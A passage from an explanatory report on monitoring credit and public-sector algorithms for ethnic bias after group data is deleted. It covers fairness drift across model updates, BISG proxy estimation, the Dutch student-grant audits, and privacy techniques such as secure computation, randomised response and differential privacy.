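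Newer models are not always fairer. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 500 emergency cases to OpenAI's GPT-5, presenting each case once with each of 32 social or demographic labels for the patient and once with no label. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as those of the earlier GPT-4o, and it seemed to do worse on several measures. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked five generations of OpenAI models to invent characters and measured how strongly the characters' traits followed stereotypes. For names, ethnicity and sexual orientation, bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Inventing characters is very different from selecting employees or treating patients, but the reversal is another reason not to assume that a new version will keep earlier improvements in fairness.

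A company may not know that its supplier has changed a model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may be randomness, and the test did not concern bias. But a company relying on last year's fairness test needs to know that it is still using the model it tested.

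Paired tests like the one by Gao and colleagues use invented people, so a company can repeat them after every update without holding anyone's sensitive data. They show whether a name or a stated characteristic changes a model's output. Because both candidates in a pair have the same address and work history, the tests do not detect the bank's original problem, in which postcodes disadvantaged a minority.

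### How common and how large drift is

Fairness drift happens, but these studies do not show what share of systems it affects. The veterans study found both stable and widening racial gaps among three similar models. In Cook County, one deployment in three had a clear effect on regressivity. The hiring tests found large differences between some models and almost none between others. No study has followed a representative sample of deployed systems, which would be needed to estimate that share.

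Researchers have studied drift in overall performance for longer than drift in fairness, but performance drift is a poor guide to fairness. Guan and colleagues review studies in which medical models lost accuracy over several years. In one study, models that predict kidney injury continued to rank patients well for nine years, but their predicted risks became less reliable. Performance can decline while racial gaps stay level, as happened with the veterans' readmission model.

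The sizes of these changes are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini moved the racial gap by 2.7 points and reversed its direction, yet both models would have passed a test with a tolerance of 3 points. Regressivity in Cook County's southern suburbs fell by about a sixth within one three-year assessment cycle. In the employment models that Ceross and Zhu tested, updating changed the gap in false positive rates by less than a point. Such changes might be too small to detect in a sample of a few hundred people, but they would affect many people in a system that decides on millions.

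Published reports probably make drift look more common than it is. Researchers who study fairness over time tend to choose settings where they expect it to change, and journals and newspapers have less reason to cover a model that stayed fair. Smart Check might have attracted little attention outside Amsterdam if its pilot had gone well. Researchers who test several groups and measures also have many chances to find a gap that changed. But the two largest studies of drift do report null results. Davis and colleagues describe gaps that stayed level, and Liu reports no effect on regressivity in two of the three areas.

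The published evidence is also biased toward understating drift, because drift goes unreported in systems that nobody tests. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

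## Whether names and addresses can stand in for deleted group data

A bank that has deleted its ethnicity data still has its applicants' names and addresses. US lenders, health researchers and regulators have long used these to estimate race when they have no record of it, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The bank could do the same for each new group of applicants without asking anyone about their ethnicity. Whether it could trust the estimated gap between ethnic groups depends on the kinds of errors in the estimates and on whether anyone can still check them after the deletion.

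### How BISG works

BISG combines two tables, which in the United States come from the census. One gives the racial make-up of the people who share each surname, and the other gives the racial make-up of each small area. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write the method as a formula:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ (the sum of this product over all groups).

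Here P(area | group) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area.

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The applicant's district is home to 0.1% of all members of group A and 0.4% of all members of group B. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for group A and 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for group B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0022, gives probabilities of about 0.27 for group A and 0.73 for group B. Including the address changes the more likely group from A to B.

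The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. The US census puts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent into one Asian group, but an Asian American with the surname Gupta is more likely than others in that group to live in the eastern states. The assumption also fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other.

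The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics questioned whether estimated race could support such a penalty. Studies of mortgage data also found that BISG tended to exaggerate racial gaps.

### From probabilities to a fairness gap

An auditor can use the probabilities to estimate the gap in approval rates in two ways. The first is to assign each applicant to the more likely group, so the applicant above counts as a member of group B. The second is to weight each applicant by the probabilities, so the same applicant counts as 0.27 of a person in group A and 0.73 of a person in group B. The auditor then calculates a group's approval rate by adding up the approved applicants' weights for that group and dividing by the sum of all applicants' weights for it.

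*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses two invented neighbourhoods to show how assigning people to groups goes wrong. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, the poor one has 30 and 70, and the auditor knows only where people live. The first two rows below are from the paper. The third reverses the second, so that the bank favours group A applicants over group B applicants in the same neighbourhood. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the bank approves group A more often.

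| Approval rates | True gap | Assigning | Weighting | All gaps the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area: everyone. Poor area: no one | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 only |
| Rich area: A 70%, B 80%. Poor area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Rich area: A 80%, B 70%. Poor area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 | −6 to 86 |

Assigning overstates the gap in every row because it labels everyone in the rich area as group A. The 30 people from group B who live there are approved at a high rate, and the auditor counts their approvals under group A.

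Assigning each person to a group can also understate a gap. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) show by how much within a single area, when approval depends on a person's group but not on their name. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of two error shares: the share of people labelled A who belong to B, and the share labelled B who belong to A. If these are 20% and 30%, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 5.

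The direction of the error is easier to predict with weighting. Chen and colleagues prove that it depends on whether one group does better than the other among people with the same name and address. If members of group B do worse than their neighbours, as in the third row, weighting understates the gap. This is a problem for a supervisor, because discrimination often involves treating otherwise similar neighbours unequally.

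A bank with a fully automated model can avoid this error for demographic parity. Chen and colleagues point out that weighting has no systematic error if the group probabilities take into account all the model's inputs, because the model's decision depends only on those inputs. Names and addresses alone would not be enough, so the bank would have to train its own estimator on real ethnicity data before deleting that data. Weighting could still have a systematic error for equalised odds, because the inputs do not determine who repays.

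### How much the data can settle without assumptions

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, examine what an auditor can learn about racial gaps in decisions without assuming anything about how decisions vary among people with the same name and address. The auditor has one data set with names, addresses and decisions, and another with names, addresses and race, but cannot match individuals between them. Racial gaps of many different sizes are usually consistent with both data sets.

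The last column of the table applies this idea. In the third row, the bank approves 77 of the 100 applicants in the rich area. Those 77 could include all 70 members of group A or as few as 47. In the poor area, anywhere from none to all of the 23 approved applicants could belong to group A. Group A's overall approval rate is therefore between 47% and 93%, and the gap in approval rates is between −6 and 86 percentage points. The range shrinks to a single value only in the first row, where the address determines the decision.

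Ranges from real data can be nearly as unhelpful. Kallus and colleagues applied the method to US mortgage applications, using county and income to predict race. Every range for the gap between one racial group and the rest included the true gap, but none ruled out a gap of zero. The data lacked surnames, which might have narrowed the ranges. A better proxy helped in a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Using genetic data, which predict both ethnicity and the right dose, the researchers showed that a dosing algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose.

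### Tests against recorded race

Some US data sets include self-reported race, so researchers can hide it, estimate the gap between groups from proxies, and compare the estimate with the gap in the self-reported data. Chen and colleagues did this with about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using location as the only proxy. Assigning each applicant a single race overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a race from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a label, compared with 6.5% at the lower threshold.

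McCartan and colleagues compared party registration among Black and White voters in North Carolina. The true gap in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG estimator estimated it at 24.1. Their method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5 from the same probabilities. BIRDiE assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share other recorded characteristics.

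A simplified example shows why this helps. In one district, 20% of applicants with one surname belong to group B, and the bank approves 62% of them. Among applicants with another surname, 80% belong to group B, and the bank approves 50%. Approval falls by 12 points as the share of group B rises by 60 points, so extending that trend from 0% to 100% gives a gap of 20 points between the groups. Weighting would put the gap at about 7 points if the two surnames were equally common. The calculation fails if the bank treats people differently because of their names, or if some names within a group go with higher incomes.

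Labelling individuals with high accuracy does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap between groups. Xin and colleagues used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters to test a version of BISG that adds first names. Of the voters it labelled White, 86% were White, and of those it labelled Black, 74% were Black. Yet it labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as White.

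The researchers then compared car insurance premiums, which in their data varied only by postal area, age and gender. When they grouped voters by reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Mislabelling alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71, because each group labelled by the proxy includes members of the other. The proxy gave $3.42 instead, because its errors also followed differences between areas that affect premiums. An auditor who saw only the $3.42 figure could not tell that one error had lowered the estimate and another had raised it.

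Accuracy also differs between groups. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, reports that BISG has an overall error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters and often mistakes minority residents of affluent areas for White people. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) evaluates estimates from names and addresses for US health records on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect ranking gets 100. The estimates scored 93.6 for Hispanic patients but only 67.5 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

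### Racial gaps in US tax audits

The best case for proxies comes from a study of US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated race from names and addresses for about 148 million tax returns for 2014. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points.

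The lower figure comes from weighting. The higher one comes from fitting a straight line to audit rates as the estimated probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1, much as in the surname example. The true gap lies between the two if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. Weighting then understates the gap.
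- Among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability of being Black more often. The line then overstates the gap. This could happen if people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and lower incomes attract more audits.

These conditions made the result far more informative, because without them the ranges of Kallus and colleagues could not show which group the IRS audited more.

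The researchers needed recorded race to check whether the conditions held and the method worked, so they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. For everyone else, the evidence did not confirm the second condition, and the true gap in the matched sample was slightly larger than the method's upper limit.

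The study also traced much of the gap among people claiming the credit to a decision to look for wrongly claimed credits rather than for all unpaid tax. So proxies can expose a large disparity that an agency did not know about and help to explain it. But the researchers could trust their range because another public body had kept race data. A bank could run the same check before it deletes its ethnicity data, but not afterwards.

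### Estimating the proxy's errors without labels

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to correct for a proxy's errors without any recorded group data. The auditor applies three proxies and counts how often they agree. If the proxies' errors are independent and each proxy does better than guessing, the auditor can use those counts to work out how often each one is wrong, then correct the measured gap.

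The researchers tested the correction on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending in the United States, using three programs that guess race from names and are right about 69% of the time. Using the guesses directly gave estimates of the gaps between racial groups that were wrong by 41% to 60% of the gaps' true size. The better of the correction's two versions reduced the error to between 6% and 32%. The other version sometimes did worse than no correction, and the researchers suggest that its assumptions may have failed in the smaller subsets of data it used.

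It is hard to keep the three proxies' errors independent when all three rely on names. If they all mistake the same Black defendants for White, their agreement makes them look accurate. A bank could instead use surname, first name and address as separate proxies. It could also run statistical tests on the guesses, but these only roughly check whether the errors are independent, and a direct check again needs real labels.

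### When the proxy itself goes out of date

Unlike a single audit, monitoring after deletion has to follow the gap for years, while the link between names, addresses and ethnicity changes. McCartan and colleagues note that births, deaths and moves often make census data out of date as soon as they are published. In the BISG example, suppose the district later has 0.2% of each group. The address then provides no information about the applicant's ethnicity, and the probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4. A bank with the old table would still use 0.27 and 0.73.

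Such changes can look like fairness drift. Suppose a bank approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B in a district where group B makes up 70% of applicants. The district's approval rate is 52%. If more members of group A move in and group B falls to 40% of applicants, the approval rate rises to 64%. Each group's approval rate is unchanged, but a bank that still treats the district as 70% group B would wrongly conclude that it was approving a larger share of group B's applicants.

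Even a current census describes residents rather than the bank's applicants. LinkedIn and Meta both use BISG to measure racial fairness, and Meta adds noise to the estimates. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) lists fitting the method better to LinkedIn's members as future work.

Before deletion, the bank could record how often its proxy was wrong for each group and keep those totals. If the two error shares added up to 50%, as in the earlier example, it could double each gap it measured later, provided the errors were unrelated to approval. But if the shares later grew to 60%, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 4, and the bank would double that to 8. The bank could not detect this mistake from its own files. Van Bekkum similarly thinks that developers probably still need sensitive data to validate software that generates proxies for sensitive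 attributes.

An old proxy is more useful for checking a model update by running both versions on the same people, as Ceross and Zhu do. Each person's estimated probabilities are the same in both tests, so any difference in the measured gap comes from the update, although the size of that difference may be wrong. Under the new-cycle reading of Article 4a, such a difference could give the bank a reason to collect real ethnicity data again.

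### Names and places in Europe

BISG needs a table of surnames by ethnic group, and Chasalow and colleagues write that such tables rarely exist outside the United States. Their method replaces the table with lists of typical names, which an expert or a language model can write. It works in three steps:

1. Software learns what the names on each list have in common and scores every other name for similarity.
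2. It sorts names with similar scores into clusters.
3. It compares how common each cluster is in different areas with the size of each group there.

Suppose one cluster of names covers 20% of residents in an area where group B makes up 20% of the population, and 45% in an area where group B makes up 70%. If each group has the same mix of names everywhere, the cluster must include 60% of group B and 10% of everyone else. The last step of BISG then works as before.

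The local comparison matters because a list alone can mislead. The language model listed "Lee" as an Asian surname, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. With local data, the method performed about as well as BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina. It also worked on Lebanese voter records, where the groups were religious sects.

Chasalow and colleagues did not test their method on a European population, and it requires figures for the size of each group in each area. Where a country publishes no such figures, the name lists must meet much stricter conditions. No member of one group may have a name on another group's list, and the lists must not favour names from particular regions. The researchers give English and Irish people as an example of groups that would be hard to separate. Some European statistics offices do publish ethnicity by postcode, but as the Dutch student-grant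 audit found, those figures may not describe the people whom a system assesses.

The approach would probably work best for minorities with distinctive names and worst for those whose families have long used the same names as the majority. Names may suggest religion, as in Lebanon, but they are almost no help in inferring disability or sexual orientation, which the deletion rule also covers.

### Whether estimated ethnicity is special category data

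A European bank also has to check whether the law allows it to make these estimates. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names (case C-184/20). The court ruled that a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, and that the GDPR's rules on special category data cover such indirect disclosure.

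There is a strong case for applying this to BISG. The bank would combine names and addresses specifically to estimate ethnicity, whereas the Lithuanian commission was not trying to learn anyone's sexual orientation. Van Bekkum also lists inference from proxies as one way for organisations to obtain sensitive data. It is a weak defence that an estimate may be wrong, because a false record of someone's ethnicity is still a record about that person.

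The counterargument is that a probability of 0.73 describes people who share a surname and a district, and reveals nothing definite about the applicant. The ruling must also have some limit, because many surnames suggest an ethnic origin and a very broad reading would turn almost any customer list into special category data. The court did not rule on such statistical estimates, but a bank that attaches a probability to each named applicant would be taking a considerable legal risk if it relied on this argument.

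If the estimates are special category data, the bank needs Article 4a or another exception to make them, and the deletion rule applies to them too. Deletion would protect applicants less than it seems to, because the bank could recreate the estimates from names and addresses at any time.

If they are not special category data, a supervisor could ask why the bank did not try proxies before using real ethnicity data, which condition (a) of Article 4a makes a last resort. The bank would have to show that the proxies were too inaccurate for its purpose, and the tests above would help it do so.

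### Consent and misclassification

Even a lawful estimate takes a choice away from people. If an applicant declines to state her ethnicity on a form, BISG estimates it anyway. She might reject the estimate if she saw it, but she probably never will. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the growing worry about inferring sensitive information without consent. They recommend using deliberately inaccurate proxies, which reveal less about each person, and correcting the errors only in the group results.

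Defenders of proxies reply that nobody uses the individual estimates to decide anything. The bank needs only two approval rates, and with weighting it never has to place anyone in a single group. If it calculates the totals and discards the probabilities at once, a wrong estimate does the applicant little direct harm. Refusing to make estimates can also leave disparities undetected, as might have happened with the IRS's audit gap.

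This reply deals with harm to individuals better than with harm to groups. Errors do not cancel out in the totals when a method misclassifies some kinds of people more often than others. If it classifies successful members of a minority as White, their approvals count towards the majority. If it identifies members of a small group poorly, it may miss a gap that affects only them. People in these groups would undergo the intrusion of being classified without getting reliable protection.

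## Measuring bias without holding identifiable group records

To monitor its credit model for bias, a bank needs each ethnic group's approval rate, not a record of which applicant belongs to which group. It can calculate these rates even if another organisation holds the ethnicity data, the data are in a form nobody can read, or any single applicant's answer may be false. The bank keeps the totals and can repeat the calculation next year without having stored anyone's ethnicity. All of these methods still require trusting someone, and most work poorly for small groups.

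### The two audits of the Dutch student-grant agency

The real system behind van Bekkum's student-grant example was tested for bias twice, first without data on students' origins and then with group totals. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency DUO used type of education, age and distance from the parents' address to give risk scores to students who claimed to live away from home. Staff then went through the students in order of score and chose whom to check. In 2023, lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they were defending against DUO had a migration background. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to investigate.

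DUO does not collect students' origins for these checks. In the first round, Algorithm Audit could test only whether staff picked students of a certain age, type of education or distance from home more often than their scores implied. PwC, a consultancy working for the education ministry, used migration statistics by postcode but could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally, according to Algorithm Audit's report on the second round, *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Before that report, investigators had relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before anyone had measured it directly.

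The second round drew on Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which knows where residents and their parents were born. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* lists the data that each side supplied. The calculation had four steps:

1. DUO sent the statistics office each student's citizen service number, education, age, distance from the parents and outcome at each stage of the checks.
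2. The statistics office linked these records to its own data on origin inside a secure environment.
3. It counted students by origin in 1,401 groups, such as university students aged 19 or 20. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.
4. It gave the totals to DUO and Algorithm Audit on 6 May 2024 and published them two weeks later.

DUO never learned any student's origin. Algorithm Audit compared students of Dutch origin with students who had a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or a parent was born outside Europe. A figure of 2.0 in the table means students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely to experience the outcome.

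| Outcome | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rated the student high risk | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Staff selected the student for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Staff selected the student, among those rated high risk | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Staff selected the student, among those rated low risk | 1.8 | 4.2 |

In 2014, students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse. The totals showed that staff selection added a larger disparity than the algorithm did, even among students with the same risk rating. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudiced officials had caused this. It identified work instructions as a possible cause, such as a rule that exempted student houses from visits.

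An auditor who had only the headline ratio of 0.9 for 2019 would have missed signs in the totals that the algorithm had not become fair. About 41% of the students with a non-European background had no usable score that year, because DUO did not know where their parents lived. Among students with a score, the algorithm rated about 48% of those with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else.

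In November 2024 the Dutch education minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, about two weeks after a court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid. Neither outcome required DUO or the auditors to have a list of students' origins.

### What group totals leave out

Totals can be used only for analyses requested before the statistics office made the tables. Algorithm Audit could not use them to determine whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because DUO knew who had misused it only among the students it had checked, and its random samples were too small. Algorithm Audit could therefore compare selection rates but not test for equalised odds.

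Rounding also makes small groups hard to assess. In 2019, staff selected about 40 students whose risk was unknown, of whom about 30 had a non-European background. That is 75%, but because both counts were rounded to the nearest ten, the true share could be between 57% and 97%. Algorithm Audit also relied on records supplied by DUO and could not guarantee that they were complete or correct.

Some auditors try to work without group data. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, re-audited DUO's algorithm with software that clusters people by similar characteristics and identifies clusters that fare worse. In the 2014 data, it found three clusters, and the algorithm had rated 50% of the students in one as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. The researchers then used the statistics office's totals to estimate that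 41% of the students in the worst-off cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the software formed its clusters from education, age and distance, the only characteristics DUO's algorithm used. It was therefore likely to rediscover the algorithm's rules, and it could not have linked them to migration without the official totals. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts. A bank could likewise use it to decide when a proper test by ethnicity is worthwhile.

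### Turning a single audit into regular checks

Statistics offices could repeat such a test every year, and the Netherlands has begun to build a tool for it. In 2025 the country's economic policy bureau, its statistics office and the benefits agency UWV developed the *Selectiviteitsscan* ("selectivity scan"). It links UWV's records to the statistics office's data on characteristics such as sex and migration background. UWV neither holds nor sees the sensitive data. The developers tested the tool on a system that UWV uses for people on unemployment benefit. *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a letter from the Dutch interior ministry to parliament, adds that the ministry is studying how to offer the tool to the whole government.

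Two members of parliament, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, want to put the approach into law. *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, their draft "framework act on testing algorithms", would let public bodies either collect special category data themselves or request custom tables from the statistics office. It would also require them to monitor their risk-profiling algorithms against a chosen fairness measure. The draft includes systems whose rules are written entirely by people, which the AI Act does not cover. Of 273 algorithms with a significant impact on people at 14 ministries, only 13 count as high-risk AI under the Act.

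This arrangement avoids the main problem with deletion. The agency has no ethnicity data to delete, and the statistics office keeps its records up to date for other purposes. Next year the agency can send its new cases and get new totals, even if its algorithm and applicants have changed. The statistics office can delete the linked file after each round.

But the sensitive data still exist in a central government file that covers the whole population. Andrus and Villeneuve's warning that states can use group data to decide whom to detain or deport applies to such files as much as to a company's. Citizens have to trust the statistics office to use the data only for statistics, and they cannot choose whether the office includes them in a test.

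The method also works only for attributes that a statistics office records. Statistics Netherlands does not track people whose grandparents immigrated but whose parents were born in the country, so the DUO audit counted them as Dutch. All the examples involve public bodies. A private bank would need a legal basis for sending its customers' records to the statistics office, and the office would need one for doing the work.

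### Calculating on labels that nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) applied it to fairness. Michael Veale, one of the co-authors, has also proposed that trusted third parties hold group data.

In a simple version, each applicant's phone splits the answer to "Do you belong to group B?" into two numbers between 0 and 99, one for a bank and one for an equality body. The phone picks the bank's number at random, then chooses the equality body's number so that the last two digits of their sum are 01 for a member of group B and 00 for a member of group A.

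| Applicant | Group (known only to the applicant) | Bank's number | Equality body's number | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 37 | 64 | Yes |
| 2 | A | 82 | 18 | Yes |
| 3 | B | 15 | 86 | No |
| 4 | A | 49 | 51 | Yes |
| 5 | B | 73 | 28 | No |
| 6 | A | 6 | 94 | No |

They calculate the approval rates as follows, always keeping only the last two digits of a sum:

1. The bank adds up all its numbers and gets 262, so it keeps 62. The equality body gets 341 and keeps 41. Together that makes 103, or 3, so group B has three members.
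2. The bank tells the equality body which application codes it approved (1, 2 and 4). For these, the bank gets 168 and keeps 68, and the equality body gets 133 and keeps 33. Together that makes 101, or 1, so the bank approved one member of group B.
3. The bank approved three of the six applicants in total. The approval rate is therefore 1 in 3 for group B and 2 in 3 for group A.

The bank never learns who belongs to group B. Its number for the first applicant, 37, was equally likely whichever group she belonged to. The equality body can't work out anyone's group from its numbers alone either. It sees which coded applications the bank approved, but more elaborate protocols can hide that too. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis with a chapter based on *Blind Justice*, reports that the method of Kilbertus and colleagues can also train a fair model and verify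 a model's outputs without requiring the developer to disclose the model.

Nobody can recover the groups from what remains once either side deletes its numbers. If both sides keep them for three years, they can repeat the sums for the applicants who repaid their loans and compare true positive rates. That would solve one of the bank's problems with equalised odds, the need to still have the group labels when the outcomes arrive.

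The cryptography does not check whether the parties act honestly, so each applicant has to trust that the bank and the equality body will not combine their numbers. The equality body has to trust that the bank reports its real decisions, and both institutions rely on applicants to answer truthfully.

The results themselves can still reveal which group a person belongs to. Suppose the bank asks the equality body how many of 3,000 applicants belong to group B, then asks again with one person left out. If the total falls by one, that person belongs to group B. The equality body would have to refuse such requests or add noise to the totals.

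### Answers that may be false

Randomised response is an older survey technique that protects people before their answers leave their hands. The bank asks each applicant whether she belongs to group B. Her phone sends the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer with probability 0.25, without telling the bank which it sent. If *p* is the probability of a true answer, then

observed share of "yes" = *p* × (true share) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − true share).

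Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − (1 − *p*)) ÷ (2*p* − 1).

If 35% of the answers are "yes", the true share is (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 20%.

The bank can estimate approval rates in the same way. Suppose 3,500 of 10,000 applicants answer "yes", including 2,150 of the 6,600 the bank approved. Using the formula, the bank estimates that group B has about 2,000 members among all applicants and 1,000 among those approved. Group B's estimated approval rate is therefore 50%, and group A's is 5,600 out of 8,000, or 70%.

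Randomising the answers makes the estimate less precise. If the true share is 20%, the variance of the estimated share, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance, is 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ *n* with *n* truthful answers. With *n* randomised answers, it is 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ (0.5² × *n*), about 5.7 times as large, so the bank would need about 5.7 times as many people to get the same precision.

The sample needed grows steeply as the group gets smaller, because false "yes" answers from everyone else outnumber the true ones. If group B makes up 2% of applicants, 26% of all answers will be "yes", but only 1.5% will be true "yes" answers from members. The sample then has to be about 39 times larger than it would with truthful answers. Among 10,000 applicants, 200 would belong to group B. If everyone answered truthfully, a 50% approval rate for the group would have a margin of error of about 7 points.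 Randomised answers raise that to more than 40 points, which is too wide for the figure to be useful.

An individual answer still reveals some information about the applicant's group. When the true share is 20%, an applicant who answers "yes" has a 43% chance of belonging to group B, and one who answers "no" has a chance of about 8%. Differential privacy limits how much changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result. The limit is at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Here a member is three times as likely as a non-member to answer "yes", so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

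This protection weakens if the bank asks the same customer again and her phone makes a new random choice each time. After nine responses, the more common answer is correct 95% of the time. The phone should therefore store its first answer and repeat it, or the bank should ask only new applicants.

### Noise in the totals, and how Meta and LinkedIn use it

A trusted organisation can get far more precise results by collecting true answers and adding noise only to the totals. Suppose an equality body knows each applicant's group and publishes the number of approvals in each group with ε = 0.1. With the usual method, the noise typically changes each count by about 14 people. That shifts the approval rate by 0.7 percentage points in a group of 2,000 and by 35 points in a group of 40. The noise must be large enough to hide any one person, and one person affects the rate more in a small group.

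Noise matters even more for monitoring, because each report has its own. In a group of 500, the noise typically moves each reported approval rate by about 3 points and the difference between two reports by about 4, so a supervisor could not distinguish a real drift of 3 points from noise.

The protection also weakens with repetition. Twelve monthly reports on the same people, each at ε = 0.1, can add up to ε = 1.2, about the same as for one randomised answer in the earlier example. A bank that tests new applicants each time avoids this build-up because each person appears in only one report, but an organisation with a fixed set of users cannot avoid it so easily.

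Meta has run this kind of repeated measurement on a large scale with its Variance Reduction System, which it built under a 2022 settlement with the US government over discrimination in housing advertising. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares the viewers' mix of sex and estimated race with that of the audience the advertiser chose, then adjusts who sees the ad next. It estimates race with BISG and adds differential privacy noise to the measurements. Liu notes that the settlement required Meta to report its progress against numerical targets to an independent reviewer every four months, with court oversight until June 2026.

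Meta's system is good evidence that a company can continually measure racial gaps, and act on them, without asking users their race. It is much weaker evidence that the measurements are accurate, because the noise added for privacy does not correct BISG's errors. Meta still holds the names and locations behind the estimates, so users have to trust it not to use them to label individuals by race.

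LinkedIn's method for its US members, called Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation, addresses part of this weakness. It combines BISG with a small survey in which members state their own race, so it does not depend on names and addresses alone. The method uses secure two-party computation to limit who can see the individual data and differential privacy to add noise to the results, since neither technique alone protects both.

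LinkedIn's approach is also harder to copy in the EU because it uses a survey. A bank that collected such answers under Article 4a would have to delete them after correcting the bias, and would need a new survey to check its estimates later.

### Proofs and synthetic records

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The bank could cryptographically seal its model and test data so that any later change would be detectable. It could then prove to a supervisor that the approval gap on those data is below 3 percentage points, without showing the supervisor the model or any applicant's ethnicity. With further proofs, it could show that later decisions came from the same sealed model.

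This solves a problem of trust, but the bank or someone acting for it still needs the ethnicity data to produce the proof. After that data is deleted, the old proof still holds for the old model and applicants, but the bank needs new data to produce one for this year's applicants. The supervisor also has to trust that the bank recorded the ethnicity data honestly and did not choose a flattering sample.

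Before deleting the ethnicity data, the bank can make a synthetic copy of its 2027 applicants that includes ethnicity. If the copy is good, the bank can keep it and run every later version of the model on it. This could reveal that an update had reopened a gap for people like the 2027 applicants.

A synthetic copy cannot reveal a shift that happened after the bank made it. In the earlier example, a new app attracted customers with shorter credit histories, and the approval rate for good applicants from a minority fell from 80% to 70%. A copy made before the launch keeps the old mix of histories, so each year's test of the unchanged model will still show an 80% approval rate, whatever happens to real applicants.

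The bank could try to update the copy by giving more weight to synthetic applicants with short histories, since it can see that these have become more common. But it doesn't know whether the new applicants with short histories come from the minority or the majority, and the copy reflects only the earlier split between the two groups. A change in who repays is even harder to account for, because the bank learns about it slowly and never by ethnic group.

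Synthetic copies are least reliable for small groups. If the real sample included only 30 people from a minority, the software could learn that group's patterns only from those 30. Generating 3,000 artificial members adds no information about the real group, although it makes the result look more precise.

### Whether Article 4a allows these methods

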